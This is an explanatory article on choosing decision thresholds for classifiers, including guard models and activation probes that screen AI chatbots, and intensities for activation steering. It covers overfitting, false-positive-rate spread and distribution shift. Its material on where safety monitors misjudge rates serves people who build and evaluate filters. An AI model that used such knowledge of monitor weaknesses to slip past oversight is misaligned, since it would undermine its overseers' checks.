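# How tuned classifier thresholds and intervention strengths carry over to new data

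## What is a decision threshold or an intervention strength, and how is one chosen?

A decision threshold is the score at or above which a classifier assigns an input to the class it is meant to detect. Spam filters, fraud alarms, medical risk models and the safety filters around AI chatbots all use one. An intervention strength is used in activation steering, a newer technique in which engineers change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal state while it runs. The strength sets how much of the pattern they add. People usually choose a threshold or strength by trying several values on a set of examples and keeping the one that does best. Whether that value still works on new inputs depends partly on the rule used to choose it and partly on how much those inputs differ from the examples.

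### From a score to a decision

Many chatbots run behind a guard model, a separate classifier that screens what users type or what the chatbot answers. The guard model gives each prompt a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher when the prompt is more likely to be harmful. A decision threshold, or cutoff, turns that score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard model flags every prompt that scores 0.5 or more, and the flag may lead to a refusal, a human review or a second check. In the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares the score to a rain forecast and acting on it to taking an umbrella.

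A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a benign input that the filter flags, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful input that it lets through. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the filter flags. The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. The two rates at a given threshold are called the operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so catching more harmful inputs generally means more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom.

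Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Prevalence is the share of harmful inputs in the data. FPR is measured only on harmless inputs and TPR only on harmful ones, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect either rate. Precision, however, falls as harmful inputs become rarer.

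AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score ranks inputs, without using any particular threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that AUC equals one half plus an average of TPR minus FPR that gives equal weight to flagging the top 10% of inputs, the top 20% and so on. A cutoff that flags half of all traffic therefore counts as much as one an operator might use, though hardly any operator would choose it. A high AUC shows that the score ranks inputs well overall, but it is weak evidence of performance at any single threshold.

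A classifier is calibrated if the probabilities it gives as scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of inputs with a score of 0.3 are harmful. A classifier can rank inputs well without being calibrated. For example, squaring every score preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, but turns a correct 0.3 into 0.09, which is too low. Engineers also use "calibrating a threshold" in a different sense, to mean setting the threshold so that the filter meets a chosen error rate on a given dataset.

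### Rules for choosing a threshold

Suppose that a filter has scored 1,000 benign and 100 harmful prompts, and that an engineer is considering three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged | FPR | TPR | Precision | F1 | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 95 | 10% | 95% | 49% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 2% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 91% | 0.65 | 0.495 |

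All three rows describe the same filter with the same AUC, about 0.96 if straight lines join the points of its ROC curve.

The easiest option is to keep the default cutoff of 0.5. Elkan explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy, which implies a cutoff of 0.5 on the probability. In the example, 0.5 produces the fewest errors, 40 against 105 at the lower cutoff and 55 at the higher one. But accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. The scikit-learn manual calls its default "hard-coded" and unsuitable for most uses. Doctors looking for tumours, for instance, would accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a cancer. The manual also shows an insurance model whose tuned cutoff is near 0.02.

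Another common rule is to choose the cutoff with the highest F1, which is again 0.5 here. F1 doesn't count the benign prompts that the filter correctly lets through. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a filter for malicious speech whose developers chose a default cutoff of 0.2 by this rule. On their test recordings, F1 was 0.9882 at 0.2 and 0.9865 at 0.5, so the choice between them made little difference for a filter that separates its own test data this well. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 had a larger effect, eliminating false alarms but increasing the share of missed attacks from 2.0% to 5.6%.

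For calibrated probabilities, Lipton and colleagues prove that the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 never exceeds 1, that cutoff never exceeds 0.5. It also depends on the other inputs in the batch. The classifier flags an input with a 10% probability of being positive if that is the highest probability in the batch. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% probability, the cutoff is about one third, so the same input is not flagged. A cutoff chosen to maximize F1 therefore depends on the data used to choose it, and it can be unstable even between samples of the same kind.

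The Youden index is TPR minus FPR, and the rule named after it chooses the cutoff where this difference is largest, which is 0.2 in the example. The rule dates from 1950, and *Impact of methodological assumptions and covariates on the cutoff estimation* (2024) counts it among the oldest and most widely used in research on medical tests. A similar rule chooses the point on the ROC curve nearest to the corner where TPR is 100% and FPR is zero, which also gives 0.2 here.

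As Baranovski points out, the Youden index does not depend on prevalence. The number of false alarms it allows for each extra harmful prompt caught therefore rises as harmful prompts become rarer. In the example, one percentage point of TPR is one harmful prompt and one percentage point of FPR is ten benign prompts, so maximizing the index can add up to ten false alarms for each extra catch. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, it could add nearly 10,000.

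Operators who worry about annoying ordinary users often cap the FPR and choose the cutoff with the highest TPR under that cap. With a cap of 1%, only the cutoff of 0.8 qualifies, and the filter then misses half of the harmful prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this type of rule at the AI company Anthropic. They chose thresholds at which their classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most of those are presumably harmless, so the refusal rate is a stand-in for the FPR.

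A later version of their system used two classifiers in sequence and set their thresholds by different rules. The second classifier, which takes more compute to run, kept the 0.1% target. The first had a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed about 10% of traffic on to the second. The first stage can have a much higher rate of false alarms because each one only leads to a check by the second classifier.

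Rules can also be combined. *Gate AI* (2026), the developers' own evaluation of a security filter for language models, looks for the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an FPR of at most 1%. It describes the 1% limit as a deployment choice, roughly the false-alarm rate above which users report fatigue and start to ignore the detector.

For the same filter and prompts, the chosen threshold is 0.2 under the Youden index, 0.5 under F1 and 0.8 under the 1% cap. A threshold depends on the goal it was chosen for, so anyone who copies one from someone else's system also adopts that goal.

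### The cutoff with the lowest expected cost

The remaining rule states the goal openly, as a price for each error. Let p be the calibrated probability that a prompt is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the prompt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, when

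(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and hence

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the cutoff. It is 0.5 when the two errors cost the same, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes, and 0.1 when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. So it can be right to act against the more probable answer. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

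The formula needs calibrated probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that scores that merely rank are not enough. The filter in the example shows how uncalibrated scores can lead to the wrong threshold. Of the 95 prompts that score between 0.2 and 0.5, 15 are harmful. That is 16%, which is lower than any of their scores, so the filter overstates the danger in this range. If a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/5, or 0.2. But the weighted errors total 120 at 0.2 (100 false alarms and 5 misses) and 100 at 0.5 (20 false alarms and 20 misses), so 0.5 is the better of the two. One can calibrate the scores first, or skip the formula and count the errors directly. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes the direct method, which is to compute the weighted total at every candidate threshold on separate data and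 choose the threshold with the lowest total.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did something close to this for a detector of requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. These weights apply to error rates, not to single prompts. In the example with 1,100 prompts, weighting the FPR ten times as heavily as the miss rate selects a threshold of 0.5, the same as weighting every error equally, because there are ten times as many benign prompts as harmful ones.

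### Activations, probes and steering vectors

The detector in that study is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, rather than text, as its input. The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, which are its activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens, which yields one score per prompt. A probe adds very little computation because the language model computes its activations anyway. As with any other filter, Kramár and colleagues compare the score with a threshold, and a score above it can trigger a safeguard.

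Activation steering uses the same numbers in the opposite direction, by changing them. Engineers first need a direction to push in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a typical recipe: average the activations over the test items that show a certain behaviour, average them over the items that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector v. While the model writes its answer, the engineers replace the activation h at a chosen layer with

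h + αv

where α is the intervention strength, also called the coefficient. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a run with that setting serves as a control.

The number α means little on its own, because its effect also depends on the length of v and the size of h. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales its vector to length 1, whereas *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately leaves each vector at the length the subtraction produces. Activations also differ in size between layers and between models. A vector of length 5 is small relative to an activation of length 100 but large relative to one of length 10. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses α as a fraction of the activation's length and tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This makes intervention sizes comparable, though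 two models may still respond differently to the same relative size.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says the choice of strength "remains largely heuristic". It suggests first finding the largest strength before the model visibly breaks down, for instance by producing output that no longer depends on the prompt. Below that strength, it suggests choosing the value that brings out the desired concept most clearly while keeping some measure of text quality within a set limit. This resembles the threshold rule with an FPR cap, and here too someone has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

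### Choosing a setting as a small act of training

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the classifier, which may have anywhere from a few to billions of adjustable numbers. They use the validation set to choose settings such as the threshold, and the held-out test set only to measure the result.

Choosing a threshold needs the same care as training a classifier because the procedure is the same: try different values of a number, measure performance on some examples, and keep the best. The chosen value scores best partly because of real properties of the classifier and partly because of chance features of those examples. Those chance features don't recur in new data, so performance on the examples used for the choice tends to overstate performance on new data. The scikit-learn documentation warns against tuning a threshold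 on the data that trained the classifier. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for doctors, says that test data must not be used to choose the cutoff and that authors should publish the cutoff they used.

Kramár and colleagues kept the prompts separate and also drew the ordinary traffic in each set from different kinds of requests. The validation set used requests unrelated to coding, and the test set used coding requests. They did this to test the threshold under a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to choose a setting and the data on which it is used. Testing on more of the same data would not have measured the effect of that shift.

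The same discipline applies to steering. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors meant to change sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and notes that picking α on the test questions would inflate the results. The study split the questions into two halves, tried eight nonzero strengths per model on the tuning half, and repeated this with five random seeds. Before running the tests, it fixed each vector's strength at the value that had most often performed best. The separation was incomplete because 12–15% of the test questions had also been used in tuning. A threshold that developers fix in this way before they see the test data, and don't change afterwards, is called a frozen threshold.

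## Why does the best setting on the tuning data do worse on fresh data of the same kind?

The setting that scores best in a search usually does so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to fresh data, even from the same source. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

### How large the winner's curse gets

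Suppose that an engineer tries m settings that are in truth equally good, and that each measured score is the true performance plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Any single score is right on average. The highest of the m scores is too high by an average of roughly

σ√(2 ln m)

The formula overstates the excess when m is small. For 20 settings it gives 2.4σ, but the exact average is 1.9σ. An accuracy of 80% measured on 400 examples has a σ of 2 percentage points, so the best of 20 such settings looks about 3.7 points better than it is. Trying 40 settings raises the excess only to about 4.3 points, and using four times as many examples halves the excess.

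Thresholds overfit less than the formula suggests because neighbouring thresholds have similar sampling errors. Cutoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, for example, lead to different decisions only on prompts that score between them, which might be 5 out of 1,000. For the FPR on a large set of n benign prompts, probability theory gives an average of about 0.63/√n for the largest error in one direction across all possible cutoffs. The standard error at a single cutoff is at most 0.5/√n, so searching every cutoff overfits about as much as choosing among six independent settings.

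Engineers rarely tune only a cutoff, though. They may also compare layers, training recipes or random seeds, as Kramár and colleagues did with seeds for their Gemini probes. The chance errors in these alternatives' scores are less correlated than those between different cutoffs.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured this effect for the settings of learning algorithms by reanalysing records of large tuning experiments. One experiment tried 500 random settings per run on ten classification tasks. For a simple linear method, with a fifth of the data held out for validation, a statistical model estimated that validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 3.0 points with 500 examples and 0.5 points with 5,000. With 500 examples, the validation set has only 100. At an accuracy near 80%, 500 independent and equally good settings would have produced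 an excess of about 12 points. The actual excess was smaller because the settings differed in quality and much of the chance error in their scores was shared. The experiment also retrained the chosen model on all the data before the final test, which probably hid some of the excess.

A setting with an inflated score can still be a good choice. In the same model, the chosen setting was 1.1 points less accurate than the best of the 500 settings when there were 500 examples, and less than 0.1 points less accurate when there were 5,000. Across all the experiments, Schneider and colleagues found that in about 60% of runs, no setting that had led earlier in the tuning would have done better on the test data than the final choice. In about 10%, the final choice did worse than the default or the first setting tried. Both figures exclude runs in which tuning could gain almost nothing.

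Averaging over several splits of the data reduced the excess. With 500 examples, five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the validation set, cut it from 3.0 points to 0.2.

### Why F1 gives unstable thresholds for rare classes

F1 is more vulnerable to this drop than accuracy. The reason follows from a result by Lipton and colleagues, who proved that when probabilities are calibrated, the best cutoff for F1 is half the best attainable F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of harmful inputs and the number of flagged inputs. Flagging one more input that has probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the input is worth flagging only if p is greater than F1/2.

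Suppose a classifier has learned nothing and gives every input the same probability, the prevalence b. Its expected F1 can't exceed 2b/(1 + b), and the best threshold is half the maximum expected F1, so the threshold is always below b and the best policy is to flag every input. That makes a poor filter. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect in a system that assigned subject terms to medical articles. They set a separate cutoff for each of 26,853 terms to maximize the average F1 over terms. Several rare terms that the classifier could not recognise were assigned to more than a third of the test articles, including "Platypus", whose cutoff was about 0.0002.

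With limited data, the same rule can push the cutoff to the opposite extreme. Suppose a tuning set has 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful, and the scores are random. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.0198. If the prompt with the highest score happens to be harmful, flagging only that prompt gives 0.18. Some high cutoff will beat flagging everything if at least one of the 90 highest-scoring prompts is harmful, which has about a 61% chance of happening. The engineer would then choose a cutoff that flags only a few prompts, because one or two harmful ones happened to score high.

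Adding tuning data helps slowly. With an uninformative classifier, the chance that the top-scoring input is positive equals the prevalence, b, whatever the size of the tuning set. Lipton and colleagues show that when this happens, a cutoff that selects only that input can beat the correct cutoff on the tuning data as long as the number of examples n is below (1 − b)/b². That limit is 9,900 examples at a prevalence of 1%, and about a million at 0.1%. An uninformative classifier is the worst case, but they expect the same mechanism to operate more generally. More data helps faster when the cutoff is tuned for accuracy, because the chance of choosing a wrong cutoff from a fixed list shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

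Researchers have tried to limit this drop by relying less on the search for a cutoff. *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an older remedy for text classifiers. If a label's F1 on validation data is below a preset value, the remedy replaces the tuned cutoff with the highest score the classifier gave any validation example for that label, so the classifier almost never assigns it. In *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) skip the search. For a version of F1 averaged over both classes, they place the cutoff halfway between the prevalence and 0.5, or at 0.255 when 1% of inputs are positive. To maximize the average of TPR and the true negative rate (1 − FPR), which the Youden cutoff also maximizes, they set the cutoff to the prevalence. A fixed rule leaves less room for the winner's curse, but it needs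 well-calibrated probabilities and an accurate prevalence.

### How far a threshold set for a false positive rate can miss

A cap on the FPR leads to a different problem. An engineer who wants an FPR of 1% sorts the scores of n benign prompts and places the cutoff at the k-th highest, where k is 1% of n. Exactly 1% of those prompts score at or above the cutoff, but the share of all future benign prompts that do so depends on which prompts were in the sample.

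One can work out the spread exactly. Give each benign prompt a number u, the share of all benign prompts that score at least as high. If scores have no ties, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since 1% of benign prompts are in the top 1%, 2% in the top 2%, and so on. A cutoff placed at a prompt's score has a true FPR equal to that prompt's u. The true FPR of the chosen cutoff is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. It is at most x exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most x, which is a binomial probability. The resulting distribution has a name:

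true FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Its average is k/(n + 1), almost exactly the target, so the rule has no built-in optimism. But the spread can be large.

| Target FPR | Benign prompts (n) | Rank of the cutoff (k) | 95% range of the true FPR | Chance of exceeding the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.025–3.6% | 37% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.48–1.70% | 46% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.81–1.20% | 49% |
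| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0025–0.37% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.048–0.17% | 46% |

The relative error in the false positive rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of benign prompts at or above the cutoff. With k = 100, the true rate is usually within about a fifth of the target. A target of 0.1%, the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues chose, requires 100,000 benign prompts for that precision. These figures assume that the prompts are independent draws from the traffic the filter will see. Near-copies make the effective sample smaller. A classifier that gives many prompts the same score may also have no cutoff that flags exactly 1% of them.

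When the FPR differs from its target, the share of attacks the filter catches changes too. The filter in the example with 1,100 prompts had a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 0.5% and 80% at 2%. If those figures were exact and the TPR rose linearly between them, a cutoff tuned on 1,000 benign prompts for an FPR of 1% could give a TPR from about 50% to 74%. The winner's curse applies again if the engineer tunes several filters this way and keeps the one with the highest measured TPR, because that filter may have come first only because its cutoff was set too low.

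Precision has a similar weakness at strict thresholds. Vemuri and Srebro (2020), in *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds*, derived limits on its error that hold for every possible threshold at once, whatever the distribution of the data. With 10,000 examples and a threshold that flags half of them, the error is at most 6.5 points with 95% confidence. The limit for a single threshold fixed in advance is 4.0 points, so covering all 9,999 thresholds adds only 2.5 points. But the limit is inversely proportional to the share of inputs flagged, so for a threshold that flags only 1%, it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. These limits describe the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

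Vemuri and Srebro also simulated 10,000 examples with a weak score. The threshold with the highest accuracy flagged a single example, which left almost no evidence about its precision. They propose comparing thresholds by the lower end of each one's confidence interval instead, so that a threshold isn't chosen for a good result based on only a few cases.

### Leaks that hide the drop

The most obvious form of data leakage is trying several cutoffs on the test set and reporting the best result, which leaves no fresh data to show the drop in performance.

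A subtler leak comes from the ROC curve. Many evaluations report "TPR at 1% FPR" by finding, on each test set, the cutoff that flags exactly 1% of the benign inputs. Finding that cutoff requires the test labels, so nobody could have set it in advance. A deployed filter has one threshold, and its FPR will differ from 1% by amounts like those in the table even if the traffic comes from the same distribution as the tuning data. TPR at 1% FPR is still a reasonable way to compare how well two scores rank inputs in that part of the curve.

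Lin and colleagues found a third kind of leak that is widespread in research on graphs, such as social networks. Researchers in this field often turn each node into a list of numbers and test the result by predicting the node's labels. A node can have several labels, so a classifier scores every label and a cutoff determines how many to assign. In hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, researchers instead told the classifier how many labels each test node really had, and it assigned that many of the highest-scoring ones. This effectively gave every node its own cutoff, set using the true number of labels. Some of the researchers openly state that they did this to keep thresholds from affecting the results.

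The size of the advantage depends on the measure. Lin and colleagues tested a method called DeepWalk on PPI, a protein network whose nodes have 38 labels on average. They compared the leak with cutoffs tuned by cross-validation and with the default cutoff. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels before computing F1, while Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels.

| Cutoff | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
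|---|---|---|
| True number of labels known | 0.641 | 0.483 |
| Tuned by cross-validation | 0.535 | 0.482 |
| Default | 0.458 | 0.183 |

Leaking each node's true number of labels raised Micro-F1 by 0.106 over the tuned cutoffs but left Macro-F1 almost unchanged, partly because the tuned cutoffs maximized F1 for each label separately and Macro-F1 is the average of those scores. The leak helps Micro-F1 directly. If a classifier ranks each node's true labels first, knowing how many there are guarantees a perfect score, while the same ranking can score far lower without that knowledge. The leak changed the gaps between the three graph methods compared, but not their order.

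### Repeated use of the same test set

Even a test set that played no part in the original tuning can become unreliable when it is reused. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how this happens in machine learning competitions. A team submits a model, sees its score on hidden data and changes the next model accordingly. The new model then depends on the hidden data, and the score can keep rising without any improvement on fresh data.

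In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. Picking the best of 10,000 independent random classifiers would have given about 52%. The analyst's accuracy was more inflated because the classifier added up hundreds of small chance correlations, instead of being a single classifier chosen because it did well by chance.

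Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout data. The analyst submits a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its value on the training set with its value on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets back only the training value. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout value with random noise added. Each answer therefore reveals very little about the holdout examples. The reusable holdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-flip experiment, and in a second experiment with some informative features the analyst still found a good classifier.

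The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this cap on "bad" hypotheses as the method's main limitation. The guarantees also require a lot of data. Dwork and colleagues' formula requires more than five million holdout examples to answer 100 questions, all to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. Their own experiment used much looser parameters than the proof requires. Some later risk certificates, which guarantee an upper limit on an error rate, build on the same idea.

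Reusing test data has done far less harm in ordinary practice than in the coin-flip experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout the competition, and their scores on a second part, used once at the end, decide the ranking. The gap between the two scores shows how far contestants overfitted the visible part. In the most popular competitions scored by accuracy, including one with over 35,000 submissions, the gap was typically below 1 percentage point, even among the top entries. Statistical tests found more differences than chance would produce, but the differences were small. The large gaps came from competitions where the test set was very small, such as 90 or 100 examples, or where the two parts were not random halves of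 the same data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and argue that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

None of the measures in that study was a TPR or FPR at a strict threshold, and a test set that is large enough to measure accuracy can be too small to measure a low FPR. An accuracy of 90% on 10,000 examples is calculated from about 1,000 errors, while an FPR of 0.1% on 10,000 benign prompts is calculated from only 10. The Kaggle result is reassuring for a low-FPR threshold only if on the order of a hundred or more benign examples score above the cutoff, and only if future traffic comes from the same source. The examples must also be independent. One of the Kaggle outliers had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Similarly, 10,000 benign prompts written from 20 templates may determine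 a threshold little more precisely than 20 prompts would.

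## What happens to a threshold when the data change?

A larger tuning set reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for distribution shift. A threshold tuned on a million English chat prompts can still be wrong for prompts in another language. What changed in the data determines how the threshold fails and whether a new one would help.

### Kinds of shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This definition is broad, so researchers divide shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, list five types for medical scans. For a threshold, the five types reduce to four, because manifestation shift (the disease looks different) and acquisition shift (the scanner is new) both change the scores within a class.

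| What changes | Names in the literature | Effect on a frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful inputs | Prevalence shift, label shift | FPR and TPR stay the same, precision changes |
| Mix of topics, users or styles | Population shift, covariate shift | FPR and TPR move towards those of the groups that have grown |
| Scores within the harmful or benign class | Manifestation shift, acquisition shift | FPR, TPR or both change, and the ranking may fail |
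| Definition of "harmful" | Annotation shift, concept shift | The decisions stay the same, but different ones count as errors |

Real shifts often combine several of these. For example, moving a filter from a benchmark to a live service usually means fewer attacks, different topics and a different content policy.

### Fewer harmful inputs

If b is the prevalence, then

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

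If half of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 45,000 of them and raises 500 false alarms, so its precision is about 99%. If one in a thousand is harmful, the filter catches 90 and raises 999 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%, even though its TPR and FPR haven't changed. To raise precision to 50% while still catching those 90, it would need an FPR of about 0.09%.

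If only prevalence changes, a threshold chosen under an FPR cap still meets the cap, but one chosen for F1 may no longer be the best. In the earlier example with 1,000 benign and 100 harmful prompts, the cutoff of 0.5 had the highest F1. With ten times as many benign prompts, F1 is 0.16 at a cutoff of 0.2, 0.42 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 0.8, so 0.8 is now the best of the three.

Calibrated probabilities also become wrong, but Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction. It is simplest in odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The odds that an input is harmful equal the odds before seeing its score, b / (1 − b), times a likelihood ratio: how much more common that score is among harmful inputs than among benign ones. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sets out, a change in prevalence leaves the likelihood ratio alone and alters only the first factor. Hence

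new odds = old odds × [b_new / (1 − b_new)] / [b_old / (1 − b_old)]

Suppose a filter calibrated on data that were half harmful gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one in a thousand prompts in the new data is harmful, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.009. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag prompts with a corrected probability of at least 0.1. This is equivalent to a cutoff of about 0.991 on the uncorrected scores, so applying a cutoff of 0.1 to those scores would flag far too many prompts.

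The correction has two requirements. The scores must be calibrated to begin with, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that modern classifiers are often overconfident. The operator must also know the new prevalence. Castro and colleagues mention that one can estimate it from a classifier's known error rates. The share of inputs the filter flags is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, so

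b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the filter flags 1.089% of the traffic, which gives the correct prevalence estimate of 0.1%. But when harmful inputs are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the true FPR were 1.1% and the operator still believed it was 1%, the same calculation would give 0.21%, more than twice the real prevalence.

### A different mix of inputs

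A filter's FPR is an average over kinds of benign input, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose it flags 0.5% of everyday questions and 5.5% of harmless questions about computer security. If security questions make up a tenth of benign traffic, the overall FPR is 1%. If they make up half, it is 3%, even though the FPR for each kind of question is the same as before.

The FPR can differ much more between kinds of harmless prompts. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), researchers set a linear probe's threshold on harmless prompts that sound alarming. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. The model itself refused only 4% of those prompts. A single FPR for the combined prompts would therefore depend mostly on how many of each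 kind the researchers had included.

The mix of cases can also differ between the two classes. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* deliberately used unrepresentative samples to set thresholds for breast cancer screening. When the cancers came from women aged 55 or under and the healthy scans from women over 55, the estimated false positive rate was 95% to 160% higher than with a representative sample. Reversing the age groups changed the rate by less than 20%.

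When the mix of inputs changes, a classifier's probabilities can stay correct even though its FPR changes. Castro and colleagues point out that if only the population changes, a correct predictor remains valid, because the same input still has the same chance of being positive. A cutoff based on expected cost would then still be right, but one chosen for a 1% FPR might now give 3%. If only the prevalence changes, the FPR stays the same but the probabilities become wrong. This holds for an ideal classifier, but a real one can still do worse on the new mix, particularly on inputs that were rare or missing in its training data.

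### A different definition of harm

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) illustrates concept shift with a continuous quantity and a cutoff above which a case counts as positive. Moving the cutoff changes the labels but not the cases. Creators of safety benchmarks also choose such cutoffs. For RTP-LX, a collection of toxicity-rated texts, *PolyGuard* (2025) counted every text rated above 1 as unsafe. For two other collections, it used GPT-4o to label each prompt twice, once with the instructions of the guard model Llama Guard 3 and once with those of another guard model, Aegis 1.0.

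Relabelling the data can change the FPR and TPR even if the scores stay the same. At a cutoff of 0.5, the filter in the earlier example flags 20 of 1,000 benign prompts and 80 of 100 harmful ones. Suppose a stricter policy reclassifies 50 of the benign prompts as harmful, and the filter had flagged 10 of those. The FPR falls from 2% to 1.1%, because the filter now flags 10 of 950 benign prompts. The TPR falls from 80% to 60%, because it now flags 90 of 150 harmful prompts.

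*GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual review of a guard model's false positives, in which the developers judged that the model had been right to flag a notable portion of the prompts. They conclude that its true false positive rate is lower than its benchmark results suggest. The developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the problem with benchmark labels is real. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers changed some labels in several benchmarks to fit a single policy, and explains that the original labels were often reasonable under their own definitions. Moving a threshold can't reconcile policies that define harmful prompts differently. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy other than agreeing on the labels and redoing some of them.

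### Threshold shift and ranking collapse

When scores change within a class, the main question is whether harmful inputs still score above benign ones. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and harmful scores with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. A cutoff of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so here it is 0.98.

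| New data | AUC | FPR at 2.33 | TPR at 2.33 | TPR with a new cutoff at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Both classes move up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| Both classes move down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Harmful mean falls to 0.5 | 0.64 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

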